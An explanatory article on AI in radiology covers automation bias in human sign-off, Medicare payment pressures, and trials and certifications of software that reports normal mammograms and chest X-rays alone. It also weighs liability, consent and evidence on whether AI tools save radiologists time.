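Feedback is better under double reading. If the other reader finds a cancer that the radiologist overlooked, they have to settle the disagreement, and she may hear about it within days. A programme that uses AI to drop the second reader loses this feedback. AI errors may also be more common outside screening. A draft report on an emergency CT covers many organs, and a radiologist who has to correct a draft every morning has a reason to keep checking. The problem is worst where disease is uncommon and the tool is good. If the AI in the example missed only 5% of cancers, the radiologist would encounter one of its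 misses about once in every 3,300 readings.

A fall in the catch rate would also be hard to see in a hospital's statistics. For every 1,000 women screened, a radiologist who finds 70% of the AI's misses disagrees with it about 0.8 more times than one who finds none. Green describes European and British data protection guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. That would be a poor test in radiology, since a careful reader and an accurate tool should agree nearly all the time.

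These are reasons to expect a lower catch rate, but they don't show how much lower it would be. A radiologist who cuts her search short will still see a large tumour.

### Payment by the study

Medicare assigns each service a number of relative value units (RVUs) for the physician's work, the practice's running costs and malpractice insurance, then multiplies them by a dollar amount called the conversion factor to set the fee. The fee is the same whether a radiologist reads the scan in two minutes or ten. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency in charge of Medicare (CMS), said in an agency press release in November 2026 that fee-for-service payment "has rewarded volume over value". He was talking about medicine in general, but the description fits reading scans well. Where a practice sets productivity targets in RVUs, an extra minute spent searching a scan doesn't count towards them.

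Since 1 January 2026, Medicare has also applied an "efficiency adjustment" that cuts work RVUs by 2.5% for most services not billed by time, including reading scans. According to the American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2026 MPFS Final Rule*, Medicare will apply such an adjustment every three years. Medicare reasons that doctors get faster at these services over time and that the existing values, which rely on surveys of doctors, rarely reflect this.

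The adjustment also lowers the official estimate of how long each service takes. A reading once listed at ten minutes is now listed at nine minutes and 45 seconds, whether or not radiologists have become faster. The 2.5% is based on five years of a general productivity index (ACC, *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*, 2025), not on timing radiologists at work.

Medicare estimated that the 2026 rule, including the adjustment, would cut radiology payments by 2%. AuntMinnie's *Medicare updates 2026* breaks this down into a 3% cut for work in hospitals and a 1% rise for imaging centres. These estimates exclude the change in the conversion factor, which rose by 3.26% for most physicians, largely because of a one-year increase from Congress. Payment for the radiologist's own work on a typical scan therefore rose by about 0.7% in 2026.

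That gain won't last, because the increase from Congress expires at the end of 2026. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) reports that rates for most physicians will fall by 2.31% in 2027. If the work RVUs stay the same, payment for the work on each scan will be about 1.6% lower than in 2025, before inflation, and a radiologist would need to read 1.7% more scans to earn the same. There may be gains elsewhere. According to the ACR's *Preliminary Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule*, Medicare estimated that its July proposals for 2027 would benefit radiology by 2%.

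Changes of this size can't turn a careful reading into a glance, but the cuts accumulate. If Medicare repeats the 2.5% cut in 2029, 2032 and 2035, work RVUs will be almost 10% lower, and a radiologist will need to read about 11% more scans to reach the same total. The American College of Radiology has told its members that to break even in 2026 they will "likely need to generate even more RVUs or capture operational efficiencies". The college has an interest in making the cut sound serious, but any practice manager would probably reach the same conclusion. NHS consultants are salaried, so they have less to gain from each extra scan, but their queue is growing too.

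### Human oversight outside radiology

Green examined 41 laws and guidelines that rely on a person to check the decisions of government algorithms, such as those used in courts, policing and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes that most evidence shows people cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. For example, police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and usually made the outcome worse.

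Green argues that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. This applies only partly to radiologists. A judge cannot observe whether a defendant will commit another crime, and if she keeps him in jail, nobody finds out what he would have done. A radiologist can see the image that the software analysed, has trained for years to interpret it, and often gets a biopsy result that settles the question. The software also doesn't outperform her at everything she looks for. So the evidence about judges and police officers is a weak guide to how well a radiologist can check an AI tool when she tries.

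Green cites research in which experts, too, deferred to automated systems, and in which training and explicit instructions to verify the output reduced this deference but didn't eliminate it. If a radiologist defers to the AI and leaves part of an image unsearched, her expertise won't help her find a tumour there.

Relying on AI may also erode the expertise needed to check it. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) warns that pathologists who leave routine classification of bone marrow cells to software may gradually lose the trained eye they need to recognise its errors. Beger and colleagues raise a similar worry about trainee radiologists, who learn by reading large numbers of ordinary scans. Both are plausible predictions rather than measured effects.

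Green also argues that human oversight shifts blame from the organisations that build and buy an algorithm to the person who operates it. The argument applies almost unchanged to radiologists who sign off on AI-assisted readings. Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology, by taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

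Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, explain how the law in England encourages this. A patient who sues the software company has to find and prove a defect in a program that even experts may not be able to interpret, and software sold without hardware may not legally count as a product. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and her employer usually pays, but only if the court finds her at fault. US law also generally holds the physician liable, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), while the software company's exposure is limited.

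Lawton and colleagues regarded radiology as a partial exception. They mainly criticised software whose recommendation the doctor can only accept or replace, whereas most radiology AI in 2024 highlighted suspicious areas and left the report to the radiologist. AI that drafts the report brings radiology closer to the arrangement they criticised.

Green opposes letting algorithms run unsupervised, and he wants agencies to show that the proposed human check works before they adopt an algorithm. Hospitals are in a better position to show this than courts, because they can compare signed reports with later diagnoses.

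### Fewer catches, better reports

Defenders of sign-off can accept much of this and still argue that patients are better off. Suppose the radiologist with 5,000 readings a year, 30 of which show cancer, would find 24 of the cancers without AI. The AI also finds 24, though not exactly the same ones. If she accepts 95% of its correct marks and has a catch rate of 70%, her signed reports identify 27 cancers. If a heavier workload halves her catch rate, she becomes a much worse check on the software, but her reports still identify about 25 cancers, slightly more than the 24 she would have found alone.

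Beger and colleagues cite two breast screening trials in support of a similar argument. With AI, the programmes did 44% and 46% less human reading and performed as well as before. But the reductions came from using fewer readers, so the trials provide less evidence about what happens when each reader hurries.

The reply also depends on how good the tool is. The table shows how many of the 30 cancers the signed reports would identify, if she always accepts 95% of the AI's correct marks:

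| AI sensitivity | Catch rate 70% | Catch rate 35% | Catch rate 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28.1 | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| 80% | 27.0 | 24.9 | 22.8 |
| 60% | 25.5 | 21.3 | 17.1 |

With the best tool, a radiologist who finds nothing the AI missed still detects more cancers than the 24 she would find alone. If she catches 35% of the cancers the AI misses instead of 70%, half a cancer more goes undetected each year. If the tool's sensitivity drops to 60%, perhaps because the hospital has changed its scanners, the same loss of attention means about four more missed cancers a year, and she finds fewer than she would without AI. The real increase might be smaller, since some of the cancers that the tool newly misses would be easy to see. But a hospital that measured its results only while the tool was working well would have little warning of it.

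## The case for letting AI report clearly normal images alone

If a hurried radiologist barely searches the images the software leaves unmarked, her signature on them adds little. Supporters of autonomous reporting conclude that she should leave the clearly normal ones to the AI and spend her time on the rest.

### Dividing the cases

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, made the general argument in a 2025 editorial that questioned the usual practice of having radiologists and AI work on the same image. Some radiologists follow the AI too readily, while others give its output less weight than its accuracy deserves, which is called automation neglect. An experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, including Rajpurkar, had already found such neglect. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves,"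 Rajpurkar said in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from RSNA, the society that published the editorial.

Rajpurkar and Topol propose dividing the work between radiologists and AI. The AI could gather the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the images, or the radiologist could interpret them first and leave the AI to write the report. A hospital could also allocate whole cases, so that the AI handles some alone. Only this last arrangement removes the radiologist from some cases entirely. They want pilot programmes to test all three arrangements in real clinics. Rajpurkar also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

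To share cases with radiologists, software needs to pick out a group of images on which it is almost never wrong, but it doesn't need to beat radiologists in general. A program might be poor at telling a tumour from a harmless cyst and still be very good at recognising a normal breast. Disease would also be more common in the images left to the radiologists, which ought to make it easier for them to stay alert.

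### Setting the threshold

The software gives each image a score for how suspicious it looks. The hospital picks a threshold, the AI reports every image below it as normal, and radiologists read the others. Suppose a programme screens N women, a share p of whom have cancer. At a given threshold, a share h of the healthy women and a share m of the women with cancer score below it. The software then clears

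N[(1 − p)h + pm]

exams, and Npm of them contain a cancer. Raising the threshold raises both h and m. The table shows three invented but plausible settings for a programme with 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer, and double reading of every exam that the software does not clear.

| Threshold | Healthy women cleared (h) | Cancers cleared (m) | Exams cleared | Cancers among them | Human readings left |
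|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 0.5% | 29,823 | 3 | 140,354 |
| Medium | 50% | 2% | 49,712 | 12 | 100,576 |
| High | 70% | 6% | 69,616 | 36 | 60,768 |

At the high threshold, one cleared exam in about 1,900 contains a cancer, compared with one in 167 among all the women. That average understates the risk of moving from the medium threshold to the high one, because it includes exams that the software would clear at medium anyway. The move clears about 19,900 more exams containing 24 cancers, or one in 830.

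The move saves about 39,800 readings, or roughly 1,660 for each of the 24 cancers in exams that no radiologist would read. A programme that finds 500 of its 600 cancers by double reading does 400 readings for each one found, so even these extra exams are a poor place to look for cancer. Radiologists would not have found all 24 anyway, since tumours that score low are often faint. But some of the 24 women will learn a year or two late of a cancer that a radiologist would have seen. How many such women are too many can't be calculated, and a programme has to decide that before it picks a threshold.

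### The Córdoba trial

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, which *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026, tested this arrangement on 31,301 women aged 50 to 71. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a paired design, in which the researchers assessed every woman's exam under two strategies. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read the exam without AI. Under the AI strategy, a program called Transpara scored it from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Because every exam went through both strategies, differences between groups of women could not distort the comparison, and no woman depended on the AI alone.

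| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy cut the reading workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. It also recalled 14.8% more women, or about 220, of whom about 190 had no cancer. The researchers had set a relative non-inferiority margin of 5%, so the recall rate failed the test, although Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it had passed. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones.

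The trial let the software clear some exams alone and gave radiologists AI help with the rest. The extra cancers came from the 11,384 exams that radiologists read with that help, because an exam the software clears can't add a cancer to the total. To isolate the effect of clearing exams, one would compare the AI strategy with AI-assisted double reading of every exam, which would presumably have found somewhat more cancers but taken nearly three times the work.

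The 19,917 cleared exams included 11 known cancers, about one in 1,800. These are known only because radiologists found them under the standard strategy. The count excludes cancers that both strategies missed, and the trial did not assess interval cancers, so 11 is a minimum. Double reading the cleared exams took 39,834 readings, about 3,600 for each known cancer, compared with 316 per cancer for the standard strategy as a whole. About one in 47 of the exams that were not cleared contained a known cancer, compared with one in 124 among all the women.

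Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, presents the result more favourably in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), which compares the 11 cancers with 54 that radiologists missed without AI. But the AI strategy missed 24 cancers that the standard strategy found, including 13 in exams that radiologists did read. Comparing 24 with 54 still gives a good result.

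ScreenPoint Medical also reports that 91% of the cancers the AI missed, evidently ten of the 11 in the cleared exams, were spotted by only one of the two radiologists. This partly answers the worry that autonomous reporting will let subtle cancers through. A lone radiologist would probably have missed about five of the 11, so programmes with one reader don't meet the demanding standard of double reading either.

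Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, which build a three-dimensional picture of the breast from several X-rays, and two were in ordinary digital mammograms. The software cleared roughly 9,100 tomosynthesis exams and 10,800 ordinary ones, so about one in 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams had a cancer, compared with about one in 5,400 ordinary mammograms. If the true rates were equal, nine or more of the 11 cancers would fall in the tomosynthesis group by chance less than one time in 50. The same cut-off score therefore seems to have carried a higher risk of clearing a cancer with tomosynthesis than with ordinary mammography.

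The risk may also differ between programmes. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 tomosynthesis exams in Norway. By the study's estimate, sending only high-risk exams to a radiologist would remove about 70% of human readings and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In Córdoba, the cleared exams contained 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found.

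Transpara is authorised in Europe and the US, but not for autonomous use. The Spanish researchers want automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI in place before any programme adopts their strategy, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

### Vara's certification

Vara, a Berlin company, says it has built that surveillance. On 2 September 2026, it announced a CE certification, which allows sale in the EU, for what it calls "autonomous triage" (Vara, 2026). The certification was the first for software that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The product is in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk.

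The certification covers organised population screening, but not women with symptoms or follow-up tests. The AI may report the screening exams it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read every other exam. A programme could therefore also drop one reader from those other exams, which would go further than the Spanish trial did.

The company credits the certification mainly to a monitoring system called ATMON. According to Vara, ATMON sets each site's operating point, the threshold below which the AI clears an exam. It then tracks changes in the mammography equipment, software health and daily performance signals. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, writes on the company's website that ATMON also monitors each site's cancer detection and recall rates. If the signals leave defined limits, ATMON returns the site to having radiologists read every exam. The company says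 it has tracked every clinical case since its first ones in Germany in 2019.

All of this comes from the company. Neither the announcement nor Muff's post gives the share of exams the software clears, the number of cancers to expect among them, or the limits that trigger a return to full reading. A programme would need all three to do the calculation in the table above. Under EU rules, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses such a product, but Vara hasn't named the one it used, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

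The Next Web also pointed out that PRAIM, the large German study that Vara cites as evidence, tested AI-supported double reading, not autonomous reporting. An older study by Vara and two hospitals, which Ridley covered in *Radiologists and AI*, is a closer match because the software reported likely normal exams and referred others to radiologists. It used nearly 1.2 million past mammograms from eight German sites and found better accuracy with less work. But it was retrospective, so the software's decisions did not affect patients' care.

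No screening programme appears to have adopted autonomous triage as of early December 2026. Muff wrote that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow", and the company leaves any rollout to national guidelines. More than half of Germany's screening programme runs on Vara's software, but a binding national guideline there requires two radiologists to read each exam, according to the PRAIM paper, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. England's ionising radiation rules would not allow autonomous triage. For now, the certification mostly gives guideline writers a specific product to consider.

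### Watching the site instead of the image

Whether ATMON could replace a radiologist's review depends on how quickly it would detect a problem. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month, roughly the average in PRAIM, or about 100 each working day. If a new scanner shifted the scores so that the software cleared 70 exams a day instead of 50, the change would stand out within a day or two, without a radiologist having to find a missed cancer.

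A gradual decline is much harder to detect. At six cancers per 1,000 women, the site finds about 12 a month, and chance alone moves that number by three or four. If detection fell by a quarter, it would take five or six months to tell the fall from chance, using a threshold of two standard deviations. A fall of a tenth would take nearly three years to detect, and by then the site would have missed about 40 cancers. Pooling data from several sites helps only if they all drift in the same direction.

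Cancers are too rare among cleared exams for re-reading a random sample to work well. If the site clears 1,000 exams a month at the medium threshold in the table, and radiologists re-read 5% of those, they will find one cancer about every seven years. Re-reading the cleared exams with the highest scores would be more efficient. Otherwise the site has to wait for interval cancers to appear.

At a debate in December 2025, Warren Gefter, a retired head of chest radiology at the University of Pennsylvania, said that autonomous AI needs reliable real-time detection of drift, and that the methods "do not exist currently" (Carey, *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*). ATMON may be the first serious attempt to provide them for mammography, but a press release is not enough to judge that. Fergus Gleeson of Oxford University Hospitals told the 2026 European congress that developers'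 surveillance of their own algorithms works poorly (AuntMinnieEurope). Vara sells both the AI reader and the monitor, so a programme has good reason to keep its own figures.

Returning to full reading also requires enough radiologists. In Córdoba, switching from the AI strategy to standard double reading would have nearly tripled the number of readings, from 22,768 to 62,602. A programme that adopted autonomous reporting because it was short of radiologists, and then let its staffing shrink to match the lower workload, would have no one to do the extra readings when the alarm went off. Keeping enough radiologists in reserve would use up some of the saving.

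Monitoring a site may count as human oversight under the EU's AI Act. Muff argues that the Act requires a human "on the loop", meaning a person who supervises the system and can step in, rather than one who approves each result. This reading is defensible, since Article 14 doesn't require a human to look at every image, but no regulator has yet applied it to a medical device. A postponement proposed by the European Commission in 2025 has gone through, and The Next Web gives 2 August 2028 as the date the oversight duty will start to apply to such devices.

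ATMON is itself software, so whether humans oversee the AI depends on what people do in the arrangement. If radiologists at the site help choose the limits, see the signals and can switch the AI off, they are overseeing it, and they are probably better placed to notice a bad scanner than a hurried radiologist signing one report after another. If the company sets the limits and the site just receives a message, the term "human oversight" overstates the site's role.

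Muff compares autonomous triage to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots. The analogy fails for the individual patient because an autopilot hands over while the plane is still in the air, whereas a woman whose cancer the AI missed last month already has a normal result. Monitoring protects women screened later, but a radiologist reading her image would have had at least a chance of catching the cancer. A site could re-read all the exams cleared since the problem began, though Vara doesn't say whether ATMON provides for that.

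### ChestLink and the ordinary chest X-ray

The first product of this kind was for chest X-rays. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, holds a Class IIb certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays that show no abnormalities and leaves all others to radiologists. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes how the company introduces the software in stages. ChestLink first analyses a hospital's old images, then produces reports that staff check, and only then reports alone.

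Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has given the most detailed account of its experience, in a case study published by Oxipit. In tests on about 20,000 X-rays, ChestLink could report 15–20% of them as normal with a sensitivity of 99.9%. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and each takes three to four minutes to read, so letting ChestLink report the normal ones alone would save 170 to 310 hours a year. The hospital hasn't done this because, according to the case study, Dutch law and the AI Act require a physician to validate the result first. The Act's oversight duty doesn't apply yet, so the current obstacle must be Dutch law.

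Researchers in Birmingham ran ChestLink on a year of old X-rays, and their lead, the radiologist Aditya Kale, gave the results in Oxipit's *Dr. Aditya Kale*. ChestLink could process 140,000 of the nearly 200,000 X-rays, and it cleared just under 15,000. Kale put the saving at 10.5% of the workload, which is correct for those 140,000 X-rays but falls to about 7% when all the X-rays are counted. He also said that ChestLink missed 1% of abnormal cases after a consultant's review. If that means 1% of the roughly 77,000 abnormal X-rays, about one cleared report in 20 was wrong, though many of the errors may have been trivial. Kale called immediate full deployment "a step too far" and preferred to run the software in the background first.

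An independent Danish study of 1,529 X-rays has clearer denominators. ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all exams, according to AuntMinnie. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* says it caught 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, and only one of the ten it missed was critical, showing a faint sign of pneumonia. Its sensitivity for critical abnormalities was 99.8%, compared with 93.5% for the hospitals' own reports.

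ChestLink clears about 7% to 20% of chest X-rays, while Transpara cleared almost two-thirds of mammograms. Women invited to screening are mostly healthy, but people who get a chest X-ray in hospital are often ill or have old scars, tubes or pacemakers. Autonomous reporting therefore brings less benefit in a hospital, and relaxing the threshold does more harm.

RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a Danish study of another tool on 1,961 patients, 63% of whom had abnormal images. At the strictest threshold, the tool cleared 24.5% of the normal X-rays. At a looser threshold that let it miss 2% of the abnormal X-rays, it cleared 52.7% of the normal ones. By these figures, about one in ten of the additional X-rays cleared at the looser threshold was abnormal. The tool made no more critical misses than radiologists did in their reports, but its mistakes were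 more serious on average. Louis Lind Plesner, who led the study, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's condition into account. He concludes that an AI reporting alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist.

The choice of denominator can make these tools look safer than they are. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran another tool at five NHS sites for a year without letting it affect patients' care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses. The paper reports the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays, but the relevant rate for a patient whose X-ray the AI has cleared is 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400.

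A busy department may well accept one in 400, especially if the alternative is a long queue or no report. Storey and colleagues suggest a more cautious use, in which radiologists still read the apparently normal X-rays but leave them until last.

### Liability and consent

Saurabh Jha, who opposed Gefter in the 2025 debate, compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine measures and no pathologist checks. Laboratories can trust those machines partly because they regularly test them on samples with known values. A hospital could test its AI in the same way on X-rays whose findings are already known, though that would cover only the kinds of image in the test set. RSNA reports that only 31.6% of the audience members who responded took Jha's side.

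Liability for errors is less settled than the technology. Suing a software company is hard, and no radiologist has read the image, so a claim would probably fall on the hospital or the screening programme. This could be better than blaming a radiologist who never had a fair chance to catch the error, if the hospital accepts the liability openly and insures against it. Leiden is working on protocols for insurance, audit logs and overrides by clinicians. Vara's announcement doesn't mention compensation.

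Patients have had little say so far. Some people in the Royal College's polling supported AI only with clinical oversight, and many of them might not accept a monitoring system as oversight. The women in Córdoba gave informed consent, but to a study in which two radiologists would read their images anyway. Patients at Leiden can view their own records, so the hospital expects it will need to mark which results came from AI and which a person has checked.

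A programme could also offer a human reading to anyone who asks for one. If one in ten of the women whose exams the AI would have cleared asked for double reading, a programme like Córdoba's would still cut its reading workload by 57%, compared with 64% if none did.

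## Whether AI tools save radiologists time

Autonomous reporting saves radiologists time. With most tools, though, a radiologist still reads and signs every case, so it is less clear how these tools would save time. Vendors and hospitals tend to use "efficiency" to cover four separate claims.

| Claim | What it means | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter turnaround | The report arrives sooner | A triage tool, for the patients it flags; faster reading, for everyone |
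| Less time per reading | The radiologist finishes each case faster | Draft reports; detection tools, if the marks save more time than they take to check |
| Fewer readings | The same number of patients need fewer human readings | Triage that drops the second reader; autonomous reporting |
| More cases per radiologist | Throughput rises | Less time per reading, if the department fills the time with more cases |

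A department can get one of these without the others. The MASAI trial, for example, cut the number of human readings without requiring radiologists to read faster.

### Triage tools shorten some waits and lengthen others

A triage tool can get an urgent scan reported sooner without saving the radiologist any time. Suppose ten head CTs are waiting, the radiologist spends six minutes on each, and the eighth shows a brain haemorrhage. Its report would be ready after 48 minutes, or after six if the tool moves the scan to the front. The radiologist still takes an hour to read all ten. The seven patients who were ahead each wait six minutes longer, so their added waiting equals the 42 minutes saved for the patient with the haemorrhage. This is usually much better overall, because delay matters far more to the patient who is bleeding.

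The time saved for flagged patients depends on how long they would otherwise have waited. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in everyday clinical use. In one of them, a haemorrhage tool at a US hospital cut the average wait for outpatients with a haemorrhage from more than 11 hours to 70 minutes. For emergency patients, whose scans were already near the front of the queue, the wait fell from 85 to 72 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues cite a fall in the median time to detect a haemorrhage from 512 minutes to 19. That result evidently comes from a study of 347 patients whose scans would otherwise have waited more than eight hours.

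Hospitals mostly buy these tools for emergencies, where the results are disappointing. In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Savage, Tanwar and colleagues tested a tool from Aidoc on nearly 10,000 head CTs (Radiology Business, *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*). For scans that showed a haemorrhage, the average turnaround was 147.1 minutes without the AI and 149.9 minutes with it (Enesco, *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*). Specificity was slightly lower with the AI, at 99.3% compared with 99.8%.

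Wenderott and colleagues pooled three earlier studies of Aidoc's haemorrhage tool and also found no significant change in turnaround time. The average fell from about 64 to 53 minutes in one study, but rose from 60 to 63 in another and from 67 to 80 in the third. The hospital with the largest rise had used the AI as a second check after the normal reading, which adds a step, so the pooled result is weaker evidence against using AI for triage than it seems.

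Studies of AI triage for lung clots also disagree. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) lists three that measured turnaround for scans showing a clot. One found a significant saving of 12 minutes. Another found a saving of seven minutes that could easily be due to chance, and the third found a fall from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes that was also not statistically significant. Patients in the third study did wait less, according to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*, but the radiologists' accuracy and miss rate did not improve. In the study with the 12-minute saving, reading a scan took 26 and a half minutes before the AI was introduced and only 12 seconds less afterward, so almost all of the saving came from scans waiting less time to be read.

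The case for triage is stronger where nobody suspects an emergency. In *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Detection and Worklist Prioritization Reduces Time to Diagnosis*, Topff, Ranschaert and colleagues (2023) found that patients were diagnosed sooner when the tool looked for clots on CT scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. Speed can also matter a great deal in stroke. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues cite a study in which AI that detects a blocked brain artery was associated with a 23-minute shorter wait between a patient's arrival and the start of the procedure to clear it. These are good reasons to buy a triage tool, but they don't show that it saves radiologists work.

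Some researchers also count the software's own speed as time saved. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 study of emergency brain scans, reports that the AI finished about 59 minutes before the radiologist and calls the difference a time gain. A patient gains those minutes only if someone acts on the AI's result when it arrives.

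### Detection tools give the radiologist more to check

In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because "we need to track down all of the detections" and work out which are false. If a tool puts two false marks on each chest CT and a radiologist needs 15 seconds to dismiss each one, she has to save half a minute elsewhere to read the scan as quickly as she would without the tool. Some tools help by measuring nodules for her. Otherwise, she has to spend less time on her own search.

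Two older studies in the review by Wenderott and colleagues measured the extra time by having radiologists look at the tool's marks only after a normal reading. Checking the marks added 23 seconds to a mammogram reading that took just under two minutes, and 22 seconds to a lung-clot CT reading that took 75 seconds. The lung-clot tool raised a false alarm on 78% of the scans without a clot, a far higher rate than that of current tools.

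When radiologists see the AI's marks during the reading, the effect on reading time varies widely between studies. In one study, radiologists who timed themselves with a stopwatch read chest CTs 22% faster with AI. In another, trainees took 18% longer, though that could be due to chance. Wenderott and colleagues pooled four CT studies and found no significant effect on reading time, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a large saving or a substantial slowdown.

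Across the whole review, 33 studies measured time. Of these, 22 reported a reduction, which was statistically significant in 13. However, over half of the review's 48 studies had a declared or potential conflict of interest, and only one of the 45 non-randomised studies had a low risk of bias. The search for studies ended in May 2023, before AI drafts were common in hospitals.

Later reviews are also inconclusive. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers three studies of reporting time for prostate MRI. AI cut the time from 170 to 66 seconds in one, made almost no difference in another, and raised it from about 4.0 to 4.7 minutes in the third. The reviewers could not combine the results. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial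 in which AI made no significant difference to how efficiently doctors interpreted emergency chest X-rays.

For breast screening, *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies as showing that AI cut reading time by 17% to 91%. The upper figure would leave about three seconds for a mammogram that normally takes 30. It was probably the share of exams that software could take off radiologists' lists, rather than the time saved on each exam. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in PRAIM, the German screening study, spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. But the researchers could time only the readings done with AI, and normal breasts are quicker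 to read anyway.

The time saved also depends on the reader. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), AI cut the median reading time from six seconds to three, with no significant change in accuracy. One experienced reader went from nine seconds to three, while two others did not speed up. Most readers spent only a few seconds on each case even without AI, so the test was not much like a working clinic.

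### The Northwestern study

Draft reports are the most plausible way to save radiologists time without having them spend less of it examining images, since drafts cut dictation. The best evidence from everyday practice comes from Northwestern Medicine, a group of hospitals around Chicago. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied a model that the group had built. It uses the X-ray, one earlier X-ray, the reason for the exam and the radiologist's name, which lets the draft follow her style. The draft is usually ready within three seconds, and she can choose to load and edit it.

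Between November 2023 and April 2024, a limited group of radiologists used the model's drafts for 11,980 X-rays, about four-fifths of them chest X-rays. The researchers compared these with 11,980 X-rays that the same radiologists had read shortly before they started using the model. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error was large, and on the researchers' figures the true average saving could be as little as 8 seconds or as much as 51.

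If the time per case falls by a fraction r, the number of cases per hour rises by r/(1 − r), which is always more than r. A radiologist who needs 189.2 seconds per X-ray reads 19.0 an hour, and one who needs 159.8 seconds reads 22.5 an hour, or 18% more.

The researchers put the total saving at just over 63 hours, which works out to about 19 seconds per X-ray. Their main estimate of 29 seconds is higher, probably because their statistical model gives non-chest X-rays, which take longer to read, more weight than their share of the total. To check whether everyone had simply become faster over those months, they also looked at a control group of radiologists who did not use the drafts and found no change.

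Radiologists reviewed 800 reports, half from each period, without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found no significant difference in accuracy or in the quality of the text. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but 400 reports in each group are too few to rule out a rise in rare ones. If serious errors had doubled from 2% to 4%, a comparison of this size would probably have missed the increase. Radiologists later corrected 16 reports from before the drafts were introduced and 17 from after, but someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected, which may take years.

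The study's main weakness is that the radiologists decided when to use a draft. If they ignored the bad drafts and dictated those reports themselves, the slow cases dropped out of the AI group but not the comparison group. The radiologists may also have been unusual. Only 12 contributed to the chest results and 15 to the others, and a few enthusiasts supplied a large share of the cases, though removing any one radiologist did not change the result. Five months is also a short time for radiologists to become careless. The researchers call for randomised studies and longer follow-up, including of burnout.

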